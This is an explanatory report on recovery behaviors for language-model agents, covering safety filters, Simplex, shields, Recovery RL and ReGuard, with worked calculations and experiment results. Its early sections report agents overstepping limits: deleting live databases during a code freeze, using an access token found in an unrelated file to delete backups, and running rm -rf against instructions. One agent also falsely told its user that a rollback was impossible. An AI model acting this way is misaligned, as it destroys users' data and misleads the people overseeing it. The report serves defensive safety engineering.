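# Recovery behaviors for language-model agents when estimated danger is high

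## Agents, danger estimates and fallbacks

A recovery behavior, or fallback, is what an automated system does in place of its ordinary behavior when its next step looks likely to cause harm. Aviation and factory control have long used fallbacks in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over from a more capable one. Fallbacks now matter for language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software. An agent's fallbacks are simpler than an aircraft's. It can stop, ask the user, or put things back as they were. The agent's ordinary behavior, which comes from training or prompting aimed at the user's task, is called its task policy.

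*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases that show the practical need for fallbacks. In each case, the agent's instructions failed to stop it from deleting a database, and a rollback or backup outside the agent's reach saved the data. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted an application's live database during a declared code freeze and then told its user that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's platform rolled the data back. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club destroyed the live database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups, but the hosting provider had its own backups.

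### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives an observation, which is a text containing the user's instructions and the record of the task so far. It then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command or function. The surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns. The agent in the experiments of Kaya and colleagues had at most 15 turns and three tools, one to run a database statement, one to list what the database contained, and one to report back to the user.

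A policy is the rule that determines an agent's next action based on what it has observed. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with its prompt and tools. Changing the prompt changes the policy, so a task policy and a fallback can use the same model.

A tool call is only text until the surrounding program executes it. Before then, a safety mechanism can inspect the proposed call and replace it if necessary.

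### Irreversible actions

How much such a mechanism matters depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, and above all on whether anyone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. First, somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, the party on whose authority the agent acts must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action is irreversible if any of these conditions fails. An email to a customer fails the third condition, however many backups exist. Compensation, such as a refund, is sometimes still possible, but it leaves a state somewhat different from the original.

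By this test, the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were irreversible for the agents and their owners, because only the hosting companies could restore the data. The same command can be reversible on one system and permanent on another. Kaya and colleagues ran agents on small open-weight models against nine database systems in their default configurations. The agents permanently lost protected data in 15 percent of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. The MySQL result is partly an artifact, because the researchers' setup cleared the change log that might have rebuilt the data, and across all systems more than half of the losses involved only a backup copy of one table. The Cassandra result is more informative, because the agents made destructive mistakes there too and the snapshots undid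 them.

Reversibility is hard to judge in advance. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings on a five-step scale for 536 tools available to agents. When one of them re-rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were more severe. Much of the disagreement was about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have been watching.

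### An example: the full disk

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to free space on a company server whose disk is almost full. The agent lists the directories by size. The largest has a name that suggests leftovers from an old migration, and nothing has written to it for a year. The task policy proposes deleting it with `rm -rf`, which removes a directory and its contents without moving them to a trash folder. The directory may hold the only copy of the company's older customer records.

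| Response | If another copy exists | If this is the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Continue: the program runs the command | The disk has room and the task is done | The records are gone |
| Ask: the agent pauses and waits for the administrator's decision | The task waits for an approval it did not need | The administrator can refuse, if they look closely |
| Abort: the agent ends the task without deleting and says why | The disk stays full for no good reason | The records survive and the disk stays full |
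| Roll back: after the deletion, the agent restores a copy it saved beforehand | The agent undoes a useful deletion | The records return |

Aborting carries some danger here, because a full disk can stop the database from accepting new orders. Rolling back becomes relevant once the deletion has gone ahead and new evidence, such as errors from the billing program, suggests that it was a mistake. Rolling back requires a copy saved beforehand, which is awkward to make on a full disk. A snapshot on the same disk keeps the old data in place, so the deletion frees almost no space until someone removes the snapshot too. Without a saved copy, the agent can only attempt a repair, which is a new plan to limit the damage, for instance by rebuilding some of the records from old invoices.

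The example is invented, but agents have made similar mistakes. In one task, Kaya and colleagues told agents that disk usage was at 95 percent and had to be reduced immediately, and agents responded by dropping the backup copy of the orders table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users of coding agents. One user had asked an agent to remove a directory only if it was empty, but the agent ran `rm -rf` on a directory full of files that existed nowhere else. Another lost years of teaching materials when an agent reorganizing folders deleted what it could not categorize. These complaints don't show how often the mistake happens, but they show that it happens outside laboratories.

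### Danger estimates and their two errors

A danger estimate is the estimated probability that a proposed action will lead to harm, now or later. We write it as d(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. A value of 0.3 means that about 30 of 100 such proposals would lead to harm if the agent carried them out. The estimate may come from hand-written rules, a second language model that reads the proposal, or a safety critic, which is a model that learns to predict harm from the situation and the action. We take the estimate as given from here on, because how to build a good estimator is a separate subject.

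The words "or later" are needed because an action can create danger before it does any damage. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away is already unsafe, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. On the server, the agent might first turn off the nightly backups to save space. This deletes no data, but it makes every later deletion harder to undo. An estimate that covered only immediate damage would score this step near zero.

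Before each step, a rule called the switch uses the danger estimate to decide whether the task policy or the fallback acts. The switch can raise a false alarm, handing control to the fallback when the proposed action was safe, or miss a danger, letting the task policy take a harmful action. Better estimates reduce both errors, but even perfectly calibrated estimates leave some. For example, if 100 proposed actions all score 0.3, a switch that stops them all raises 70 false alarms, and one that allows them all misses 30 dangers. A later section discusses where to set the switch's threshold.

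Danger estimates can easily produce false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule, written by a language model, that flags permanent deletions. It covers every use of `rm`, even on `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded code libraries that a programmer can fetch again in minutes. The rule is a reasonable definition of permanent deletion, but it would stop an agent at nearly every routine cleanup if used as a danger estimate.

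A safety system that raises false alarms risks being turned off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Auto GCAS, which takes over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Yet during the system's development, one pilot had said that a single unneeded fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues note that elevator doors need the opposite balance, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is far worse than stopping unnecessarily.

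### A penalty or a switch

There are two main ways to use a danger estimate. One is to subtract it from the reward while training a single policy. If r(s, a) is the reward for an action, training maximizes

r(s, a) − λ · d(s, a)

summed over the steps of the task, where λ is a weight that the designer picks. The other is to leave the task policy's reward alone and let the estimate decide which of two policies acts:

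- if d(s, a) ≤ ε, execute the task policy's action a;
- if d(s, a) > ε, hand over to the fallback.

Here ε is the switching threshold.

A hypothetical example shows how a danger penalty differs from a switch to a fallback. Suppose freeing the disk earns a reward of 10, doing nothing earns 0, and the deletion has a danger of 0.3. With λ = 20, the deletion scores 10 − 6 = 4, so training encourages it. With λ = 40, it scores −2, so training discourages it. But if the reward then rises to 20, the deletion scores 8 and training encourages it again. Under a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh any danger. A switch with ε = 0.2 blocks the deletion whatever the reward, even when the benefit would justify the risk. However, the designer can change ε without retraining anything, and can build and test the fallback separately.

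Hobbs and colleagues find the same division in safe reinforcement learning, where one group of methods changes the objective and the other puts a protective mechanism around the learner. *Recovery RL* (2020), a method for robots covered in the next section, belongs to the second group. The rest of this report is about the switch.

### Simplex, shields and safety filters

Control engineers were using switches of this kind by the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, addressed the problem that factories kept outdated software because a bug in an upgrade could halt production. Their Simplex architecture let new control software run while a trusted safety unit stood ready to take over. In demonstrations, they invited audiences to plant bugs in the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing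 on its end, and the bugs did not make the control worse.

Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the design its best-known form. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the simple one and the features of the complex one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not alter its items, set a time limit, and check that the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

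A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list. Simplex therefore checks instead whether the simple controller could still cope with the result if the command went ahead. If that is in doubt, the switch rejects the command. The Boeing 777 uses a similar approach. Its sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

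The switch therefore has to act early. Foo's slides on the 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, compare a late switch to braking a car just before it hits the wall. The handover should happen at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system back without breaking a limit on the way. For the customer records, the recovery region is roughly the set of states in which some copy still exists, because no fallback can restore them after the last copy is gone.

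*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning systems. Designers state a safety rule in a formal logic, for example that the water in a tank must never fall below one liter. An algorithm then uses a simplified model of the environment to work out in advance which actions could make a violation unavoidable. The resulting shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step or corrects the learner's choice only when it is unsafe. It does not change the reward.

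Control theorists call these methods safety filters. Hsu and colleagues describe a safety filter as something that monitors a running system and changes its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The ideal filter overrides only actions that would take the system outside the largest set of states from which safety is still achievable. The difficulty is to intervene rarely but still in time. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a robot that never moves will not collide with anything and an agent that aborts every task will not delete any records.

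Real filters fall short of the ideal partly because of how they test for safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three designs that check whether a backup maneuver would succeed, and notes that such a filter may intervene even when the ordinary controller would have stayed safe by itself. One of the three, gatekeeper, reduces these interventions by searching for the latest moment at which the backup would still work. According to *Physical AI* (2026), safe switching also needs rules for returning control that neither compromise safety nor make the system switch back and forth.

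*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to generative AI. In its hypothetical example, a filter changes a chatbot's cooking instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl. This extension is difficult because classical filters depend on either a model of how the system behaves or a fallback that engineers already trust. *Recovery RL* instead uses data to learn where the danger lies and how to get away from it.

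## Recovery RL: two policies and a switch

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues designed *Recovery RL* for robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot has to try unfamiliar actions to improve, and some of them cause accidents. If it tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge, somebody has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can continue. Recovery RL trains a task policy only to earn the task reward and a recovery policy only to get away from danger. The switch between them relies on a learned safety critic.

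### The safety critic

The designer supplies a constraint signal, c, which is 1 if the current state breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. In a maze, c = 1 means that the robot has hit a wall. This signal registers an accident only once it has happened, so the method also needs a forecast. The safety critic, a neural network, provides one as a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and proposed action a. The definition of Q is recursive:

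Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the robot takes there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the robot has hit a wall, c = 1. An episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends at the first violation, so the second term vanishes and Q = 1. If the robot has not hit anything, Q is γ times the average Q one step later.

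The critic learns from transitions, which are records of single steps. For each transition, the training program computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimates and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to it. At first, only the actions just before a collision get high values. With further training, actions two steps before a collision also get high values, then those three steps before, and so on. The program trains two copies of the critic and, as a precaution, uses the higher of their estimates.

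The action a′ comes from the combined system, in which the recovery policy takes over whenever needed. A move toward a wall therefore scores low if the recovery policy can reliably turn the robot around in time. Simplex uses a similar test, but its engineers already trust the simple controller, whereas Recovery RL has to learn both the recovery policy and the test from data.

### Why Q is not a probability

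With γ = 1, Q would be the probability that the robot ever violates the constraint. With a smaller γ, Q also depends on how far away the violation is. Suppose γ = 0.8 and an action leads to a 50 percent chance of a violation exactly ten steps later, with no other danger. Then

Q = 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.054.

If the switching threshold ε is 0.1, the robot carries on, although half of such runs end in an accident. If the chance of an accident stays at 50 percent as the robot gets closer, Q rises to 0.084 at eight steps away and 0.105 at seven, where it first passes the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 therefore doesn't cap the chance of harm at 10 percent.

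γ and ε determine how early the switch intervenes. For one maze, the researchers used γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15. A collision that is certain to happen then triggers the switch two steps ahead, because 0.5² = 0.25 is above ε but 0.5³ = 0.125 is below it. A larger γ gives an earlier warning, but the researchers' plots of the critic show that when γ is too large, high values spread across the whole maze and the critic no longer separates safe moves from unsafe ones. A later section covers general rules for choosing ε.

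### The switch and the recovery policy

The threshold divides all pairs of a situation and an action into a safe set, where Q ≤ ε, and a recovery set, which contains the rest. When the robot is next to a wall, moving away may be in the safe set while moving forward is in the recovery set. Because the critic scores actions as well as situations, the switch can reject a dangerous move before the robot makes it. A critic that scored only situations could detect the danger only after the robot was in a dangerous situation.

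Each step then runs as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic computes Q for that action.
3. If Q ≤ ε, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. The robot observes the new situation, the reward and the constraint signal.
5. The program stores the step and updates both policies and the critic.

The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low Q and receives no reward for the task. The researchers built two versions. The model-free version is a network that outputs an action directly, and training adjusts it toward actions that the critic scores lower. The model-based version learns to predict how the scene will change. At each step it simulates hundreds of possible action sequences and picks one with a low total Q. Both versions only need to bring the robot to a nearby safe state, whereas some earlier methods had to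 return it to its starting point, which can be impractical.

Learning the critic and the recovery policy from scratch would require many accidents, so the researchers pretrain both on offline data, meaning transitions collected before the robot starts on its task. These data include deliberate violations. For the mazes, the researchers placed the simulated robot at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper lifts a block, they guided the gripper toward the block and added random noise close to it, so that blocks often toppled. Of the 20,000 transitions in this second dataset, 363 contained a violation. The data don't need to include successful attempts at the task. After pretraining, the critic and the recovery policy keep learning from what the robot does.

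### Action relabeling

When the recovery policy takes over, the robot executes that policy's action instead of the one the task policy proposed. Recovery RL still trains the task policy as if the robot had executed the proposed action, a technique called relabeling.

Suppose a robot faces a wall with its goal on the other side. Its task policy estimates a future reward of 5 for going forward and 3 for going left, the first step around the wall. The task policy proposes going forward, the switch rejects the proposal, and the recovery policy backs the robot up to a spot worth 2. Without relabeling, the program stores the executed action and updates only its estimate for going backward. The estimate for going forward stays at 5, because no stored transition records the result of that proposal, and the task policy proposes it again on the next visit. With relabeling, the stored transition pairs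 the proposal to go forward with the spot worth 2. The estimate for going forward drops, and once it falls below 3, the task policy proposes going left.

Relabeling treats the recovery policy as part of the environment, so the task policy trains as if a dangerous move had the same result as a recovery move. As a result, the task policy learns only that going forward near the wall is unproductive, which depends on the recovery policy being there. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed actions, since they need to learn what each action really does.

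### Experiments

The researchers tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with 10 training runs per task, each using a different random seed. In three tasks, a point moves through a plane with obstacles or walls, and a fourth is a maze that the robot sees only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper lifts a red block from among others without toppling any, and one of them adds a second arm that moves in and out of the workspace. The researchers also ran a physical test with three seeds, in which a da Vinci surgical robot used overhead camera images to bring its tip within 2 millimeters of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

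The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five earlier ones, each of which trains a single policy with a safety penalty or constraint. Four of the five used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison is close to a direct test of using a penalty versus switching between policies.

The main measure was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical robot. An overly cautious robot can get a high ratio despite succeeding less often. For example, 100 successes with no violations give a ratio of 101, while 1,000 successes with 19 violations give about 50. But excessive caution doesn't explain Recovery RL's results, because it also succeeded about as often as the best alternative, or more often, in every simulated task except the one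 with the moving arm.

Some details of the comparison favored Recovery RL. The researchers tuned γ and ε for their own method, then reused those values for the others, though they tuned the penalty weights separately. On the physical robot, they compared Recovery RL with only one of the five earlier methods and with a learner that ignored safety. In the two block-lifting tasks, Recovery RL with a model-based recovery policy clearly beat the earlier methods, but with a model-free one it did much worse. The researchers suspect that planning ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

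They then removed parts of the method one at a time in the block-lifting task without the moving arm. Performance fell sharply without pretraining, but much less when they pretrained the critic and the recovery policy and then stopped updating them. Without relabeling, the robot rarely succeeded. Results stayed good with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000 and got much worse only below that. If the smaller set had the same proportions as the full one, it contained only about 18 violations.

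Two outside tests were less favorable. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) reports results from rerunning the published code on other control tasks, with γ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. The robot did not reach a reasonably high reward overall, though in one task it began to find high-reward states after about 400 episodes and had few violations from then on. With these settings, even a violation that is certain to happen triggers the switch only one step ahead, which leaves the recovery policy almost no time to prevent it.

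Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the method in a driving simulator in *SafeRL-Kit*. Their version of Recovery RL completed the route most often, in 78 percent of attempts, but it averaged 14 violations per episode, compared with 3 to 9 for methods that optimize a single policy under a constraint. They think errors in the critic probably caused the extra violations. They also skipped pretraining, let episodes continue after a violation, and set γ to 0.99 and ε to 0.1. With those values, a violation certain to occur 229 steps later would, in principle, trigger the switch. Neither test refutes the original results, but both suggest that the method needs careful tuning and good offline data.

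### Violations during recovery

The researchers also measured how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The table gives these shares for the model-based version, except on the physical robot, where they ran only the model-free version. The middle column follows from γ and ε. Violations in the other two simulated tasks were too rare to give a useful share.

| Task | Steps before a certain violation at which the switch acts | Share of violations with the recovery policy in control |
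|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 5 | 58% |
| Block lifting | 6 | 98% |
| Block lifting with a moving arm | 8 | 27% |
| Physical robot | 5 | 0% |

So in most of the simulated tasks, the critic usually recognized the danger, but the recovery policy failed to escape it. The researchers find this encouraging. They suggest that where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the same switch could call a human supervisor instead.

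This suggestion has two limits. First, if the critic recognizes a danger too late for anyone to prevent the accident, the failure still counts against the recovery policy in the table. A human called two steps before a collision might do no better. Second, on the physical robot, the critic had not triggered the switch before any of the violations, so it would not have called a human either.

### Better warnings

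The critic can be inaccurate in situations unlike those in its training data. To address this, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses the same recursion to train a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high in such situations. The switch hands control to the recovery policy if either the estimated danger or the uncertainty is too high. In a test where a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector over three sessions of three hours, the arm averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 32 when the switch ignored uncertainty and 56 without any recovery policy. The final success rate was 83 percent with the uncertainty check and 66 percent without it. The benefit was smaller in a simulated task where the robot carried a nut to a peg, with 14 percent fewer unsafe events than when the switch used danger alone.

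In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) replace the critic with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. It simulates the task policy's next few steps and adds up the predicted violations. When they put Recovery RL's critic back in, failures rose in all four simulated tasks, by 92 percent in a task with a rolling ball and by 14 to 32 percent in the others, though the smallest increase was within the variation between runs. On a physical robot, their full system had 73 percent fewer failures during training than a method with no protection.

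These designs also differ in which policy's behavior they predict. In *Agile But Safe* (2024), which concerns a four-legged robot that runs at over 3 meters per second, the estimate describes what happens if the fast task policy stays in control. This switch can intervene earlier than necessary, because the recovery policy might still have kept the robot safe if it had taken over a few steps later. The critic in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) estimates whether the recovery policy would stay safe if it took over. This allows later intervention, but if the critic wrongly predicts safety, there is nothing left to fall back on, so its training penalizes that error more heavily than the opposite one.

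### Training the recovery policy first

Several later systems train the recovery policy in its own stage and then freeze it. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) uses three stages. First, a robot moves at random and a critic learns to estimate danger. Next, a recovery policy learns to lower the critic's estimate. The task policy starts learning in the third stage, with the critic and recovery policy already in place. The first two stages involve no task reward, so the recovery policy isn't tied to one task.

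Li and colleagues freeze the recovery policy because they have too few examples of failure to keep improving it safely. Shithil and Liu give the more general reason that a recovery policy acts close to the point of failure, where experimenting is most likely to break something. They train theirs on 200 recordings of a person steering a robot arm out of trouble. Freezing is also consistent with the original Recovery RL ablation, in which stopping the updates after pretraining did little harm to the results.

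Training a recovery policy in advance also causes failures, however. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated walking robots with recovery policies prepared beforehand. This reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with standard training. But the robots had also fallen while the recovery policies were being trained, 17,723 times for the four-legged Ant. With those falls included, the reductions shrink to factors of about 21, 2 and 3. The overall reduction is larger if several tasks share one recovery policy.

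### When the two policies conflict

A robot can also get stuck between its two policies. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives it toward the target, the recovery policy drives it back, and the robot shuttles along the edge of the recovery set. This happened even after both policies had finished learning. To address this, they give the task policy a bonus for proposing actions close to the recovery policy's when the situation is dangerous.

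The task policies were also tested alone, with the recovery policy switched off. A policy trained without any protection had a violation score of 15.8. Training alongside a recovery policy reduced this to 8.0, and adding the bonus reduced it to between 4 and 6, with slightly less task reward. The task policy had learned some caution, but not enough to make the recovery policy unnecessary. This evidence comes from a single simulated navigation task.

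Relabeling doesn't suit every training method either. Recovery RL trains its task policy off-policy, so it can learn from actions that another policy chose. Many systems use on-policy methods, which assume that the policy being trained produced all the data. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that relabeling biases these methods. Their method leaves the recovery steps out of the task policy's update but still counts the rewards that follow. It also adds a term that trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only when the recovery succeeded.

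They also built an on-policy version of Recovery RL for comparison. On Ant, the robot fell about 52,000 times with this version, compared with 38,000 times with no recovery policy. This is weak evidence against the original method, because their version has no safety critic. It switches to the recovery policy whenever the robot's posture is outside a permitted range, regardless of the action the task policy proposes. The range widens during training.

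The Ant result shows how much depends on the recovery policy. Ant's recovery policy completed only 70 to 91 percent of its rescues in a replay test, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the other two robots. With substandard recovery policies, another simulated robot, Walker2D, had about three times as many falls as with no recovery policy and failed to learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it in task training.

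## What changes when the agent is a language model

*Recovery RL* showed that a separate fallback can work for robots. Whether the idea carries over to an agent that acts through text and tools depends on four premises:

1. The danger is visible before the harmful step.
2. From that point, some fallback can lower it.
3. The switch fires while the fallback can still do so.
4. The fallback costs less than the harm it prevents.

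All four premises can hold in the full-disk example. The proposed command names the directory, so a check can detect a permanent deletion. Refusing the command preserves the records. The check runs before the command does, and waiting an hour for the administrator does far less harm than losing the records. In other tasks, at least one premise fails.

### Testing the premises on software

Danger is in one respect easier to see in software than on a robot, because a check can read each tool call before it runs. But the text of the call often leaves out what makes it dangerous, such as whether another copy of the directory exists. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 combinations of model and agent software on 263 risky skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. When a skill was plainly malicious, the agents acted unsafely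 in 22 percent of runs on average. When the risk depended on context, such as what the user had authorized, the average was 36 percent, and the agents warned the user less often.

Danger can also build up over steps that look harmless individually. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that computes two scores before each action, one for the immediate hazard and one for the risk accumulated over the run. The guardrail then passes, holds or blocks the action.

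The premise that some fallback lowers the danger is easier to satisfy in software, because a software system often stays as it is when the agent does nothing, whereas a moving car keeps moving. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut off recorded agent runs at a risky decision and had 20 models write the next action. Every refusal counted as safe, partly because the study defined the risk in each case as something the requested action could cause. In real tasks, doing nothing can also be dangerous. A full disk stops new orders, and a database migration that halts halfway may leave neither the old version nor the new one working.

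The fallback may also be a person, who can know facts that are not in the text, but a person is not always available. When Shang and colleagues edited cases to remove a review that would have happened before the action took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. In one case, models at first withheld customers' personal data from an outside party, but sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and could no longer be reached.

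Language-model agents differ most from robots in the timing of the switch to recovery. A robot's danger estimate usually rises over several steps, for example as it approaches a wall. A language-model agent can list directories for twenty turns with almost no danger and then propose a command that is certain to destroy records. The switch therefore has to score the proposed action as well as the situation, as Recovery RL's critic does. One step of warning is enough if blocking the command prevents all the damage, but not for actions such as turning off backups, where the harm comes later.

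Handing control back also works differently for a language model. In Shithil and Liu's robot system, control returns to the task policy once its proposals pass the danger and uncertainty checks again. This works because the recovery policy has moved the robot by then. But blocking a language model's command leaves the files unchanged, and given the same text, the model will probably propose the same command again. The fallback therefore has to add something to the text, such as why the command was blocked or the user's answer.

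Whether the fallback prevents more harm than it causes depends heavily on false alarms, because an agent takes so many steps. If a switch wrongly stops 1 percent of safe actions, a task with 200 steps has two needless interruptions on average. Each causes little delay when the user is at the keyboard but can stall the work for hours when the agent is running overnight.

### How ReGuard works

ReGuard is the closest direct adaptation of these ideas to language models. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing guardrails only block outputs, which doesn't help a car already heading for an obstacle. ReGuard instead learns a monitor and a fallback together from simulated outcomes.

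The designer first defines a failure margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far a state of the world s is from failure and is negative once a failure has happened. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total price of the cart. The margin depends only on the state of the world, so it is negative after a crash even if the advice that led to the crash was polite and sensible.

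The safety value function then describes how well the agent could do from its current position:

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s))

Here z is the agent's record of what it has observed and done. For each policy, we take the smallest margin that ever occurs, and V is the largest of these minimums. Suppose a car can only steer left or go straight. Steering left gives it clearances of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 meters before the road opens up, and going straight gives 1.2, 0.5 and −0.1. The smallest clearances are 0.3 and −0.1, so V = 0.3 and the car can stay safe by steering left. If V is negative, no policy avoids failure.

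To judge a particular action a, ReGuard uses

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), V(z′)},

where s′ and z′ are the state and the record one step later, and we ignore chance for simplicity. Q is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes action a and then does its best to stay safe. Recovery RL's critic estimates a discounted probability of a violation, whereas this Q is a distance, and high values mean safety. That gives the switch a natural threshold at zero. If Q is positive, the task policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts, choosing the action with the highest Q.

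Standard training methods may not converge on this formula, so the researchers add a discount factor γ of 0.99:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)}

As in Recovery RL, the discount limits how early the switch can act. Suppose a car has 0.7 meters of clearance at every step until an unavoidable crash, where the margin is −0.1. By this formula, Q is slightly positive 15 steps before the crash and turns negative at 14 steps.

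### Tokens as actions

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. ReGuard trains the model so that the logits are Q values, which makes each token an action. But the world changes only when the message is complete, so ReGuard gives each token the margin of the current state, except the token that ends the message, which gets the margin of the next state.

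The Llama 3 models used here have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Searching all of them for the safest one would probably produce gibberish, so ReGuard considers only the original model's most likely tokens, just enough to cover 90 percent of the probability. Researchers more often keep a model's language intelligible by penalizing it for drifting from its original logits. Pandya and colleagues avoid this penalty because it could stop the model from learning the correct sign of Q, which the switch depends on. After training, the fallback adds a weighted Q to the original logits and samples from the result, which keeps its sentences coherent.

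The guardrail is a single fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about one billion parameters. It uses the sign of Q to monitor the agent and, as the fallback, chooses the action with the highest Q. It needs no access to the agent it protects, so the same copy can protect different agents.

### ReGuard's results

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a road 3 meters wide with two round obstacles. The model reads a text description of the scene and picks one of three steering options by writing a single token, so this doesn't test the method for longer messages. The table shows how each system did when it drove by itself.

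| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained on that controller's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

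ReGuard performed fairly close to the controller with exact knowledge, although it used only text. Training on real outcomes worked far better than training on another model's safety judgments. The comparison with general models is less informative, because much stronger models have come out since and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning.

ReGuard was worse at monitoring than at driving. Its monitor correctly allowed 99 percent of proposed actions after which the fallback could still rescue the car, but blocked only 56 percent of those after which the fallback would fail. ReGuard therefore overestimates its ability to recover. This is the more dangerous error for a switch, because it hands over control too late for the fallback to rescue the car.

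The shopping test was much smaller. The agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the same Llama model without the training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. A two-cart difference is weak evidence, and the task hardly needs a learned fallback, since a simple program that removes the five most expensive items lowers the total as far as the limit allows.

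In a third test, ReGuard gave advice in full sentences to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver reached the goal in 44.9 percent of runs without ReGuard and 64.2 percent with it. ReGuard intervened at 62 percent of steps. For a driver that listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the success rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. ReGuard learned to stress the danger to this driver and put the maneuver in capital letters.

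ReGuard's prompt included the correct maneuver, so the test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a way out. Including the maneuver probably accounts for much of the gain. When the untrained Llama model got the same help and spoke at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 82.4 percent of runs, compared with 84.9 percent with ReGuard. Training made more difference with the driver who wanted urgency, who reached the goal in 53.3 percent of runs with ReGuard and 42.9 percent with the untrained model.

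### Why stopping and late warnings fall short

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a switch around three Llama models of different sizes that were steering the car. They compared it with a monitor that could only stop the run, which they made by retraining LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, for driving. The monitor had the fewest failures of all the systems but no more successes than the unprotected models.

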